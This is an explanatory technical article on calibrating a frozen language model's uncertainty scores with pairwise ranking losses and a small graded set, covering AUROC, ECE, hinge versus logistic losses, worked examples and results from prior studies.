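# Calibrating a model's uncertainty with pairwise ranking losses and a small labelled set

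## What is being calibrated and how success is measured

Uncertainty estimation gives each of a language model's answers a number that is higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. This is useful because wrong answers usually read as smoothly as right ones. Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' factual questions and cannot retrain it. Staff check 300 of its past answers and find that 90 are wrong. They want to use these checked answers to build a small program that flags likely errors in new, unchecked answers.

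The language model here is frozen: its weights stay as they are, and so do its answers. The 300 graded answers form the adaptation set, the small program is the scorer, and the number it attaches to an answer is an uncertainty score. Confidence is the same thing with the order reversed. (Usage varies. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, keep "uncertainty" for the spread of a model's predictions, which has no true value to check against, and "confidence" for its belief that an answer is correct, which does.)

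The company might want the scorer to rank answers by risk or to estimate each answer's probability of error. If staff have time to recheck 50 answers a day, they need the 50 riskiest, and the numerical values of the scores don't matter. If the company wants to refuse every answer with more than a 20% chance of error, the score has to be a true probability. A pairwise ranking loss, which compares a wrong answer with a right one and pushes their scores apart, trains the ordering but does not by itself produce true probabilities.

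### The raw scores

A scorer starts from signals that the frozen model already produces. The probability of the answer takes the least compute. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, and the negative logarithm of that product is the uncertainty score. Long answers score as more uncertain simply because more probabilities are multiplied together, so some variants average the negative log probabilities over tokens instead. Another signal, token entropy, uses the full list of candidate tokens at each step, computing −Σ p log p over their probabilities. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

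Measuring agreement between samples requires no access to the model's probabilities. The user asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and compares the answers. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest formulas, for a model that marks student work. If ten runs produce one grade seven times, another twice and a third once, the number of distinct answers is 3, one minus the majority share is 0.3, and the entropy over the answers is about 0.80. For free text, methods such as semantic entropy first group the samples by meaning, because "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer.

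Stated confidence comes from asking the model. The model can write a percentage in its reply, or the user can show it its own answer and ask whether that answer is true or false. The probability it assigns to "True" is a score known as P(True). Internal-state measures use the network's attention weights or its hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer.

These signals can disagree about a single question, as Liang and colleagues illustrate with a small Qwen model. On a mathematics question, the model's samples agreed on the same wrong answer, which suggested the answer was safe, but its hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. On an opinion question, its token probabilities were spread over many phrasings of one view.

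### Ordering and probability are different achievements

Discrimination is how well the scores rank wrong answers above right ones, whatever their numerical values. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so answers given a 30% chance of error should be wrong 30% of the time. Either can be perfect while the other is poor. Suppose three of ten answers are wrong. Giving all ten a 30% chance of error is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate the wrong answers from the right ones. Giving the wrong answers 99% and the right ones 98% ranks them perfectly but greatly overstates the chance that the right ones are wrong.

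Suppose three of ten answers are wrong. A forecaster that gives every answer an error probability of 0.30 is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are useless for finding the three errors. A second forecaster that gives each wrong answer 0.51 and each right answer 0.50 ranks the answers perfectly but is badly calibrated, because none of the answers with a stated 50% risk are wrong and all of those with a stated 51% risk are.

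The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw one wrong answer and one right answer at random, and call their uncertainty scores W and R. Then

AUROC = P(W > R) + ½ P(W = R).

*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) explicitly states the convention that ties get half credit. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The constant forecast ties on all 21, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. Scoring right answers 0.51 and wrong ones 0.50 ranks every pair correctly and gives an AUROC of 1. Changing the scores doesn't affect the AUROC as long as their order stays the same.

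Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Sort the answers into bins by confidence. For a bin k that holds n(k) of the n answers, with observed accuracy a(k) and average stated confidence c(k),

ECE = Σ (n(k)/n) × |a(k) − c(k)|.

In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compute the ECE with ten equal-width bins. They point out the degenerate case in which the ECE is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5, as with the constant forecast. For the 0.51-and-0.50 scores, the ECE depends on the bins. If both values land in one bin, the average stated risk is 0.503 and the observed error rate is 0.30, so the ECE is about 0.20. If a bin edge falls between them, the ECE is about 0.50. Coarse bins can hide miscalibration. If five of the ten answers had been wrong, the single-bin ECE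 would have been almost perfect, at 0.005.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of error and y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it is a fair overall summary but a poor way to tell which of the two is at fault. In the example, the constant forecast gets 0.21 and the perfectly ordered scores get 0.247, so the constant forecast rates better even though it is useless for flagging errors. Getting the ordering right first still makes sense, because the ordered scores are easy to repair. Replacing 0.51 with 1 and 0.50 with 0 makes every measure perfect. No such relabelling helps the constant forecast, because it gives every answer the same probability.

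Real uncertainty scores can also do well on AUROC and badly on ECE, or the reverse. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang et al., 2026) reports both, along with Brier score. For Qwen3-4B on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, P(True) had the best AUROC of the methods listed, 0.858, but an ECE of 0.535. A measure of how widely the sampled answers scatter had a much better ECE, 0.222, which was among the lowest, but its AUROC of 0.338 means that it tended to rank right answers as riskier than wrong ones.

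Selective accuracy is the accuracy of the answers that remain after the most uncertain share is refused, and it is the measure closest to what a user notices. When three of the ten answers are refused, accuracy on the rest is 100% with the ordered scores and averages 70% with the constant forecast, which can only refuse at random. However, a strong model does well on this measure even if its uncertainty scores are poor. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that its measure of selective coverage, the share of answers a system can keep, varied by 0.41 across models but only 0.29 across estimation methods, largely because the models' base accuracy ranged from 48.0% to 70.7%.

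One correction is to measure how much of the possible gain over random refusal a score captures. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) plots the quality of the kept answers at every refusal rate and takes the area under that curve. It subtracts the area for random refusal, then divides by the same difference for an oracle that refuses the worst answers first. The result is 1 if the score matches the oracle, 0 if it does no better than random refusal, and negative if it does worse.

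### No raw score is reliable everywhere

There would be little need to train anything if one raw score ordered answers well on every dataset. Agnimo and colleagues tested whether 46 uncertainty estimators track hallucination, meaning statements unsupported by the evidence the model should rely on. They used four tasks and three models, giving 12 dataset-and-model panels. The tasks were short factual answers, long encyclopedic answers, answers that must stay faithful to a supplied text, and questions about things that do not exist, which the model should decline to answer. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models for one example of each kind of score, with answer length as a baseline.

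| Raw score | Short facts | Long answers | Supplied text | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Average token entropy | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Semantic Density (agreement) | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| P(True) (stated confidence) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| AttentionScore (internal state) | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Answer length | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

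Semantic Density is the best of these on short facts but worse than chance on two other tasks. AttentionScore and answer length show nearly the opposite pattern. For Llama-2-13B on the supplied-text task, answer length was the strongest signal, with a score of 0.75. Hallucinations appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of answers and 85% of the longest fifth. A trained scorer should beat this length baseline before anyone credits it with detecting uncertainty.

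The study measures this instability by ranking the estimators within each panel and comparing the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. When the model was fixed and the dataset changed, average τ was only 0.09 to 0.13. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.1 means that 55% of estimator pairs keep their order and 45% swap. When the dataset was fixed and the model changed, τ ranged from 0.30 to 0.71. The lowest ranks were more stable than the highest. An estimator that measures how far an answer's hidden state lies from a fitted reference distribution ranked among the worst five in 10 of the 12 panels.

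Claim-conditioned probability, which checks whether alternative tokens would have changed the meaning of a claim, was the most consistent of the methods that performed well. Its average AUROC stayed between 0.61 and 0.73 on all four tasks. But it fell to around chance or below on both Llama models among supplied-text answers of similar length.

The models in this study are small and old (Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2) because the human labels for the supplied-text task cover only certain models' answers. Two of the three also come from one family, so the study may understate how much the model matters. Raw scores remain unreliable in newer models. In tests by Srey and colleagues, answer probability for Qwen-3-4B had an AUROC of 0.738 on TriviaQA but 0.330 on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure entities. For Ministral-3-8B, the AUROC on PopQA was 0.874. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty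 in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) scored Gemma 3 27B by how well its answers agreed across five paraphrases of each question. The AUROC was 0.761 and the ECE 0.223 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.334 and 0.920 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

An AUROC of 0.33 can be more useful than one of 0.5, because reversing the score would give 0.67. But we need some graded answers from the task at hand to tell that a score needs reversing, which is the simplest argument for an adaptation set.

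Ou and colleagues provide some evidence to the contrary. They compared 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and programming and found that two agreement scores performed best overall. But a method with the best average can still do poorly in some cases. One of the two had an AUROC of 0.757 for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA but 0.483 on the programming benchmark HumanEval. P(True) had the highest AUROC for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, but only 0.523 for Llama-3.2-1B on the same benchmark. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 methods on five models and found that they consistently performed worse when uncertainty came from ambiguous questions or from several valid answers, and not only from missing knowledge.

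A single AUROC pooled across datasets is not enough to decide which uncertainty score is better, because it also compares wrong answers from one task with right answers from another. For example, a score might give 0.1 to right trivia answers and 0.2 to wrong ones, but 0.8 to right mathematics answers and 0.9 to wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1 within each task. If the tasks are mixed equally and have equal error rates, the pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because every wrong trivia answer scores lower than every right mathematics answer.

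Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for this effect in 35 scores on 11,019 saved answers from Stable LM 2 12B across four tasks. In 239 of the 595 pairs of scores, one score beat the other on every task in the held-out half of the data. For 66 of those 239 pairs, some mix of tasks made the other score come out ahead in the pooled result. The search allowed any mix, including unrealistic ones, and many reversals depended on how the answers were graded. Making each score's ranks comparable across tasks removed all 66 reversals. Reports of a pooled AUROC should therefore include the per-task figures and the mix of tasks.

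### The steps of the task

1. Collect answers from the frozen model and grade them, to make the adaptation set.
2. Choose which of the model's signals the scorer will use, and how large the scorer should be.
3. Train the scorer with a pairwise ranking loss, so that wrong answers get higher uncertainty than right ones.
4. Convert its scores into probabilities, using graded answers kept out of the training.
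5. Test the ordering and the probabilities separately, on answers that played no part in the earlier steps.
6. Repeat the tests on data unlike the adaptation set before relying on the scorer there.

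## How a pairwise ranking loss works

A loss is a number that measures how badly a scorer is doing, and training adjusts the scorer to make it smaller. For a pairwise ranking loss, call the wrong answer's uncertainty score w, the right answer's score r, and the gap between them d = w − r. The pair is in order when d is positive. (Many papers work with confidence instead, which reverses the signs.)

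### From counting pairs to a trainable loss

The most direct loss is the zero-one pair error, which is 1 if d is negative, ½ if d is zero and 0 if d is positive. The AUROC is the average of 1 minus this error over all pairs, so the average error is 1 − AUROC, and minimising it maximises the AUROC. *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (Gao and Zhou, 2012) states the same identity for a whole population of answers.

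Unfortunately, the pair error is almost useless for training. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A slight change in a score doesn't alter the pair error unless two scores happen to cross, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere. In practice people train on a substitute that has a useful slope. The two common ones are

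hinge loss = max(0, m − d)

logistic loss = log(1 + e^(−d)).

In the hinge loss, the margin m is the gap at which a pair's loss becomes zero. The logistic loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows but never reaches zero.

Both losses are high when many pairs are out of order. With the logistic loss, every tied or misordered pair has a loss of at least log 2 (about 0.693). Dividing the average logistic loss by log 2 therefore gives an upper limit on the average pair error, though often a loose one.

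### What the gradient does

The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to d is −s, where

s = 1 / (1 + e^d).

Since d = w − r, the derivative of the loss is −s with respect to the wrong answer's score w and +s with respect to the right answer's score r. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises w and lowers r by the same amount, s times the step size. The value of s is ½ for a tie, approaches 1 as a pair gets more badly misordered, and approaches 0 as a pair gets more clearly ordered, so badly misordered pairs get the largest updates.

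The hinge loss has a cruder gradient. Its magnitude is 1 for every pair whose gap is below the margin and 0 for every pair above it, so a pair just short of the margin is corrected as strongly as a badly misordered one.

In a real scorer, all the scores come from the same parameters, so training can't change each score separately. The change to a parameter θ is proportional to s × (∂w/∂θ − ∂r/∂θ), where w is the wrong answer's score and r is the right answer's. Training therefore increases θ when doing so would raise w more than r. A parameter that adds the same amount to every score, such as a constant at the end of the scorer, has zero gradient, so training never changes it.

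### Six answers, worked through

Suppose three wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, and three right answers have 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong answer with each right answer gives nine pairs. The right answer at 0.6 scores above the wrong answers at 0.4 and 0.3, but in the other seven pairs the wrong answer has the higher score, as it should. The AUROC is 7/9, or 0.778, and the average pair error is 0.222.

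Here are the losses for one misordered pair and one well-ordered pair, with a hinge margin of 0.5.

| Wrong, right | Gap d | Pair error | Hinge loss | Logistic loss | Logistic push s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.6 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.371 | 0.310 |

The logistic loss pushes the misordered pair harder, but less than twice as hard, because the scores are close together on the logistic function's scale. Dividing every gap by 0.1 before computing the loss would change the two values of s to 0.953 and 0.0003. Many implementations therefore include such a divisor, usually called a temperature.

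We take one step of gradient descent, with a step size of 1, on the logistic loss averaged over all nine pairs, without a temperature. For simplicity, we let each score move freely. Each answer's score changes by the sum of its three pushes divided by nine.

| Answer | Score before | Change | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9 | +0.119 | 1.019 |
| Wrong | 0.4 | +0.158 | 0.558 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | +0.167 | 0.467 |
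| Right | 0.6 | −0.172 | 0.428 |
| Right | 0.2 | −0.140 | 0.060 |
| Right | 0.1 | −0.132 | −0.032 |

The right answer at 0.6 moves the most, because it belongs to both misordered pairs. After the step, all nine pairs are in order and the AUROC is 1. The average logistic loss falls from 0.597 to 0.474. One score is now above 1 and another is below 0, so the scores can't be probabilities. The six scores still add up to 2.5, because each pair raises one score by exactly as much as it lowers the other.

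### What the logistic loss learns

In the example, each answer had its own score. A real scorer uses only signals such as token probabilities, so answers with identical signals get the same score even if some are right and others wrong. If we assume unlimited data and a scorer flexible enough to fit any pattern, we can work out what that score will be.

Take two kinds of answer, A and B, with error probabilities p and q. Draw one of each. With probability p(1 − q), A is wrong and B is right. With probability q(1 − p), it is the other way round. If both are right or both are wrong, they don't form a pair. Let a be A's score minus B's. The expected loss is

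p(1 − q) log(1 + e^(−a)) + q(1 − p) log(1 + e^a).

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

e^a = p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)),

and taking logarithms gives

a = log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)).

So the best gap between two kinds of answer is the difference between their log-odds of error. If A is wrong 50% of the time and B 20% of the time, the best gap is log 4, or 1.39.

All the kinds of answer can reach their best gaps at once if the score equals the log-odds of error plus some constant c. Gao and Zhou prove that reaching them all at once is possible for the logistic loss and for the exponential loss, e^(−d), where the best gaps are half as large. Most other pairwise losses don't have this property. Gao and Zhou also prove that the AUROC is below its best possible value by at most twice the square root of the excess logistic loss. This guarantee is loose, since an average loss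 within 0.01 of its minimum only guarantees an AUROC within 0.2 of the best.

The loss can't determine the constant c because it depends only on the gaps between scores, which stay the same if 2 is added to every score. Scores of 0 and −1.39 fit error rates of 50% and 20% if c is 0, but 12% and 3% if c is 2. The ranking is the same either way, but a company that refuses answers with more than a 20% chance of error would refuse the first answer if c is 0 and neither if c is 2. Graded answers kept out of training can be used to recover the constant, as a later section explains.

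One benefit of losing the constant is that the share of errors in the training data doesn't affect what the model learns from the loss, given enough data. Suppose the company keeps all its graded wrong answers but throws away a random half of the right ones. The odds of error double for every kind of answer, so all the log-odds rise by log 2 and the gaps between them stay the same. Uematsu and Lee, in *On Theoretically Optimal Ranking Functions in Bipartite Ranking*, describe the best ordering in terms of a likelihood ratio, which here is how much more common an answer's signals are among wrong answers than among right ones. That ratio doesn't depend on the overall error rate.

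These results don't show that a pairwise loss beats ordinary cross-entropy, which trains a scorer to predict whether each answer is correct on its own. With unlimited data, a flexible scorer trained with cross-entropy also learns the log-odds, including the constant. Gao and Zhou cite earlier proofs that such single-answer losses also lead to the best AUROC. If a pairwise loss gives a better ordering, the reason must be that the data are limited or the scorer is too simple to represent the true log-odds.

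Limited data also weaken the log-odds result. After the update step above, all nine pairs were in the correct order. Multiplying the new scores by ten would cut the average loss from 0.474 to 0.088 without changing that order. When a scorer can order every training pair correctly, the loss keeps falling as the scores spread out, so the size of the gaps depends on how long training ran. Stopping early or penalising large parameters limits the gaps, but their size then depends partly on those settings.

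### Why the hinge loss can tie answers with different risks

For the hinge loss, the expected loss for two kinds of answer is lowest when the gap between their scores equals the margin, however different their error rates are. Kinds with error rates of 50% and 51% have the same best gap as kinds with 10% and 90%. With three kinds of answer, these best gaps can't all be achieved at once. If the margin is 1, the middle kind should score 1 above the lowest and the highest should score 1 above the middle, which puts the highest 2 above the lowest instead of 1.

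Even with unlimited data, minimizing the hinge loss can give the same score to answers with different error rates. Suppose three equally common kinds of answer have error rates of 40%, 50% and 70%, which meet the conditions of a counterexample by Gao and Zhou. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 put them in the right order, and the expected hinge losses for the three pairs of kinds add up to 1.06. Scores of 0, 0 and 1 reduce the total to 1.04, the minimum, so answers that are wrong 40% of the time get the same score as answers that are wrong 50% of the time.

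The hinge loss is not consistent with the AUROC, meaning that driving it to its minimum doesn't guarantee the best AUROC. Uematsu and Lee proved this, and Gao and Zhou later gave a simpler proof. Gao and Zhou also show that a convex loss is consistent if it has a slope at every point, never rises as d grows, and is still falling at d = 0. The logistic loss meets these conditions, and so does the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − d)². The plain hinge loss is also consistent if the signals fully determine whether an answer is right, but uncertainty signals rarely come close to that.

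In the example with three kinds of answer, the tie lowers the AUROC from 0.634 to 0.612. With only a few hundred graded answers, sampling noise is probably a bigger problem. Still, the logistic loss is the better default because it doesn't have this flaw and takes no more compute.

### Margins that are too large and scores that saturate

If the scores can take any value, the size of the margin only sets their scale. Doubling the margin and all the scores doubles the hinge loss and changes nothing else. The size matters when the scores are bounded, most often between 0 and 1.

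If the margin m is larger than every gap d, the loss for each pair is m − d, and the average loss is m minus the difference between the average score of the wrong answers and the average score of the right answers. The order of the answers then affects the loss only through those two averages.

If the margin is too large, the hinge loss can favour a scorer that ranks answers less well. In the six-answer example, the average score is 0.533 for wrong answers and 0.3 for right ones, so with a margin of 1 the average hinge loss is 0.767. A second scorer that gives every wrong answer 0.5 and every right answer 0.3 has an AUROC of 1 but a higher loss, 0.8. Training with this margin would therefore favour the first scorer, even though it gets two pairs wrong. With a margin of 0.1, the second scorer's loss is 0 and the first scorer's is 0.078.

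With unlimited data, if scores must lie between 0 and 1 and the margin is 1 or more, the loss is lowest when every answer with an above-average error probability scores 1 and every answer with a below-average one scores 0. In the company's case, where 30% of answers are wrong, an answer with a 35% chance of error would get the same score as one with a 95% chance. With only two possible scores, the scorer couldn't pick out the day's 50 riskiest answers. A smaller margin avoids this, and a later section covers margins that vary from pair to pair.

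Saturation is a separate problem that also affects the logistic loss. Scorers often produce an unlimited number z and squash it into the range from 0 to 1 with u = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gradient for z is then the push s multiplied by u(1 − u), which is nearly zero when u is close to 0 or 1, so training barely corrects the scorer's most confident mistakes. For example, if a wrong answer is at 0.01 and a right answer is at 0.99, which is about the worst mistake possible, the push is 0.727, but multiplying by 0.0099 leaves only 0.007. A pair tied at 0.5 gets 0.125, about 17 times as much.

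Computing the loss on z, and squashing the scores only afterwards if at all, fixes this. The same pair then has a gap of −9.19 and gets a push of almost 1. This also makes the log-odds result possible, because scores between 0 and 1 can't be more than 1 apart, and even error rates of 20% and 50% need a gap of 1.39.

### Where the loss came from

Pairwise losses were already standard for tasks such as ranking search results when researchers applied them to neural networks' confidence. Two papers, one on images and one on text, developed the idea for classifiers. Both trained the whole model with an added ranking term, whereas here the model stays frozen and only the scorer is trained.

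Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, faced a shortage of wrong answers. An image classifier gets nearly all of its training images right by the end of training, so there is little to compare. Their solution was to record how often the classifier had got each image right so far, on the assumption that images it often got wrong were harder. Their Correctness Ranking Loss compares two images with success rates c₁ and c₂, where c₁ is the higher, and confidences k₁ and k₂:

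loss = max(0, (c₁ − c₂) − (k₁ − k₂)).

This is a hinge loss whose margin is the difference between two images' success rates. If the classifier got one image right in 90% of passes and another in 40%, the loss for that pair is zero only if the first image's confidence is at least 0.5 higher. Pairs with equal success rates add nothing to the loss.

Moon and colleagues paired each image in a batch of 128 with the next one, and the last with the first. This takes 128 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 8,128. They added the ranking loss to the usual cross-entropy loss with equal weight.

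They tested three networks on three image datasets, with five runs each. Their main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among the answers a system keeps, averaged over every share it could keep, so lower is better. For a DenseNet network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the area fell from 0.0718 to 0.0618. Accuracy also rose, from 75.39% to 76.82%, which lowers the area by itself. But the area also fell, from 0.0386 to 0.0326, after subtracting the area for a perfect ordering at the same accuracy, so the ordering improved too.

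The ranking loss had the smallest area in six of the nine combinations of network and dataset. The figure of seven given in the paper's text is the count for the accuracy-corrected measure. The ranking loss was compared with methods including Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 50 times with random parts switched off and so takes much more computation to use.

Calibration improved over ordinary training in all nine combinations. For DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the ECE fell from 12.67% to 8.59%. The margins may have helped, because they tie differences in confidence to differences in observed success rates. But dropout had a lower ECE on the same test, 5.59%, even though its ordering was worse.

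This loss can't be applied directly to a frozen model, because the company has only one grade per answer and no record of how the model's answers changed during training. If we use those grades as success rates, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the margin is 1 for every pair of a right and a wrong answer. That margin is too large for confidences between 0 and 1, and it pushes them towards the two extremes, so the score becomes a yes-or-no label.

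Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *The Art of Abstention*, worked with text classifiers such as BERT. For each pair in which the classifier made a larger error on one example than on the other, they penalised it for being more confident on the first. In terms of uncertainty, the penalty for a wrong and a right answer is

max(0, −d)².

They called this error regularisation, and others call it the confident-error regulariser. It has no margin. In the six-answer example, only the two misordered pairs count, and they contribute 0.04 and 0.09. The gradient is proportional to the size of the mistake, so it shrinks to zero as the pair approaches a tie. The penalty is zero if every answer gets the same score, so it can't train a scorer alone. In Xin and colleagues' method, the ordinary classification loss keeps the scores apart. The penalty also fails Gao and Zhou's test, because it is flat at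 d = 0.

They tried two ways of measuring error. One used whether the classifier was right or wrong at the current training step. The other averaged each example's errors over training so far, much as Moon and colleagues had done, and compared the worst 20% of a batch with the rest. Neither was consistently better. If we take the best result in each case, the area under the risk-coverage curve was about 10% smaller than without the penalty, and accuracy hardly changed.

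That 10% is probably too high, because it is based on the better of two variants, chosen after the results were known. Individual results varied widely. For BERT-large on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the current-error version reduced the area by 24%. For BERT-base on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, the averaged version increased it by 2%.

Later tests of the penalty have given mixed results. Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, ran it ten times on each of six text tasks and found that results varied considerably between runs for every method they tried. They concluded that the classifier's highest class probability, with no special training, remains a strong baseline. They singled out Monte Carlo dropout as a significant improvement. Their measure of ordering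 equals the AUROC when there are no ties.

The penalty did better in *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on models that predict the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. On average across five language models and four confidence measures, it improved every measure of ordering on all three tasks without reducing accuracy. Training directly on the ECE worsened both the ordering and the accuracy.

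The penalty helped less for legal articles that the court rarely found violated. Santosh and colleagues suggest that such cases seldom appeared in the same batch as others they could be compared with. The same problem arises whenever errors are rare and batches are small. If a model is right 90% of the time, 43% of batches of eight answers contain no errors, and so no right-wrong pairs to compare. The company can avoid this problem because a small scorer can process all 300 answers at once and compare each of the 90 wrong ones with each of the 210 right ones.

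A more recent variant drops the individual pairs and compares averages. Liang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CURVE*, used it in a system that predicts collisions from driving video. For each batch, they compute the average uncertainty W of the wrong predictions and R of the right ones, and add two terms to the loss:

max(0, R − W + 0.1) + max(0, 0.5 − W).

The first is a hinge loss on the averages with a margin of 0.1. The second sets a floor of 0.5 under the average uncertainty of wrong predictions, so that their scores can't all drift towards zero. Unlike a pure ranking loss, this second loss changes if we add a constant to every score. The scores still aren't probabilities, because 0.5 is a fixed setting and not an observed error rate.

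Comparing averages takes little compute, but it can miss mistakes in the ordering. For the six answers, W is 0.533 and R is 0.3, so both terms are zero and training would stop with two of the nine pairs still out of order. The *CURVE* experiments don't test this loss separately from the rest of the system, so they don't show how much the loss contributed.

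## Collecting and grading the small labelled set

With unlimited data, a flexible scorer trained on the logistic loss learns the best ordering. The company has only 300 graded answers, so the scorer's ordering depends heavily on which answers were graded and whether the grades are correct.

### Which answers to collect

The questions should be a random sample of customer questions from the company's logs. The company runs the frozen model on each one with the same prompt and settings as in normal service, and records the answer and the signals the scorer will use.

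Many public datasets supply a right and a wrong answer for each question, which saves collecting and grading answers. But a scorer trained on them can learn how invented wrong answers are worded rather than how uncertain the model is. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) measured this problem with a crude comparison of the answers' words that used nothing from inside the model. Its AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.98 on four datasets with ready-made answers, but about 0.5 on two datasets where graders had judged a model's free-form answers.

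They also ran 22 detection methods on those two datasets. On one, only two methods reliably beat chance. Both were probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states and graded answers. On the other, where the answers had to stick to supplied documents, no method was significantly better than chance, so having graded answers doesn't guarantee a useful scorer.

When only a limited number of answers can be graded, it is probably more useful to grade answers to new questions than more answers to the same question. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes trained on 10 sampled answers per question did almost as well as probes trained on 100.

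### When errors are rare

If all 300 answers were right, a pairwise loss would have no pairs to train on. Cross-entropy would still run, but the scorer would only learn to mark every answer as right.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) shows that a probe can be overconfident on hard questions even when errors in its training set are merely scarce. The researchers trained probes on 1,000 easy questions, on which each of three models was more than 90% accurate, and tested them on harder ones. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 24.7% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, correctly. The probe that read its hidden state after each answer was far too confident there, with an ECE of 0.551.

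To remedy this, they impaired the model on purpose while collecting training data, either by switching off random parts of it (dropout) or by training it to forget (unlearning). They then used the probe trained on this data on the original model. Dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 tests, mainly through better calibration. But AUROC fell in six of the 12, including five of the six in which the probe read the hidden state after the answer, as a scorer for finished answers would. Artificial errors are therefore a poor substitute for real ones when the goal is ranking.

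If 5% of answers are wrong, staff must grade about 800 to find 40 real errors. They can find them faster by grading the answers with the highest raw uncertainty first. Choosing answers this way doesn't change how likely an answer with given signals is to be wrong, so the training data stay sound as long as the scorer takes the raw score as an input too. But it does change the AUROC measured on those answers. Discarding correct answers at random doesn't change the AUROC but distorts the probabilities. It is safest to add extra errors only to the training data, and to use a simple random sample to convert scores to probabilities and to test them.

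The kind of wrong example matters too, and calibration can't always make up for a bad choice. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, predicting from a model's hidden state whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They trained one classifier on unanswerable questions with their original passages, which were on topic but didn't contain the answer, and another on the same questions with the passages deleted. They gave both classifiers the same answerable examples and calibrated both on the same realistic data.

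The table shows the results on new articles from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset.

| Model | Unanswerable examples in training | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original passages | 0.947 | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Deleted passages | 0.923 | 0.106 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Original passages | 0.934 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Deleted passages | 0.904 | 0.121 |

Most of the difference in Brier score came from discrimination. Calibration couldn't remove that part of the difference, because it doesn't reorder the scores. Validation on deleted passages didn't reveal the problem, because nearly every layer tested looked almost perfect on them.

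The advantage didn't hold in every setup. Deleting the passages worked slightly better when Zhang and colleagues used either a simpler classifier for Gemma or Qwen's last layer, and combined the result with the model's output probabilities. Whether a passage contains an answer is also a different question from whether the model's answer is right. Still, the study is a good reason to train on mistakes the model makes in use rather than on obviously wrong answers written for training.

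### Splitting by question

Training, conversion and testing each need their own graded answers. The company might use 150 for training (45 wrong), 50 for conversion (15 wrong) and 100 for testing (30 wrong), so that each part has the same 30% error rate.

All answers to one question, and to close rewordings of it, should go in the same part of the labelled set, because the question alone can give away much of the grade. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained a scorer on real grades but replaced every answer with an incorrect one, so that only the question carried information about the grade. This scorer did about as well as a probe trained on the real answers, though much worse than the same scorer trained on the real answers. If a question appears in both training and testing, the scorer can learn in training that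 the model tends to get that question wrong. Questions about the same document can leak information in the same way, so Zhang and colleagues tested on articles they had not used for training.

Many studies split their labelled answers into only two parts. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) collected about 1,000 answers for each of seven benchmarks and used 80% for training and 20% for testing, with the same error rate in both. That leaves about 200 test answers per benchmark. If a fifth of them are wrong, the 40 wrong and 160 right answers form 6,400 pairs of one wrong and one right answer.

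### Many pairs are not many data

The 6,400 pairs reuse the same 200 answers. Each wrong answer appears in 160 pairs, so one wrong answer with an unusually low uncertainty score can put up to 160 pairs out of order.

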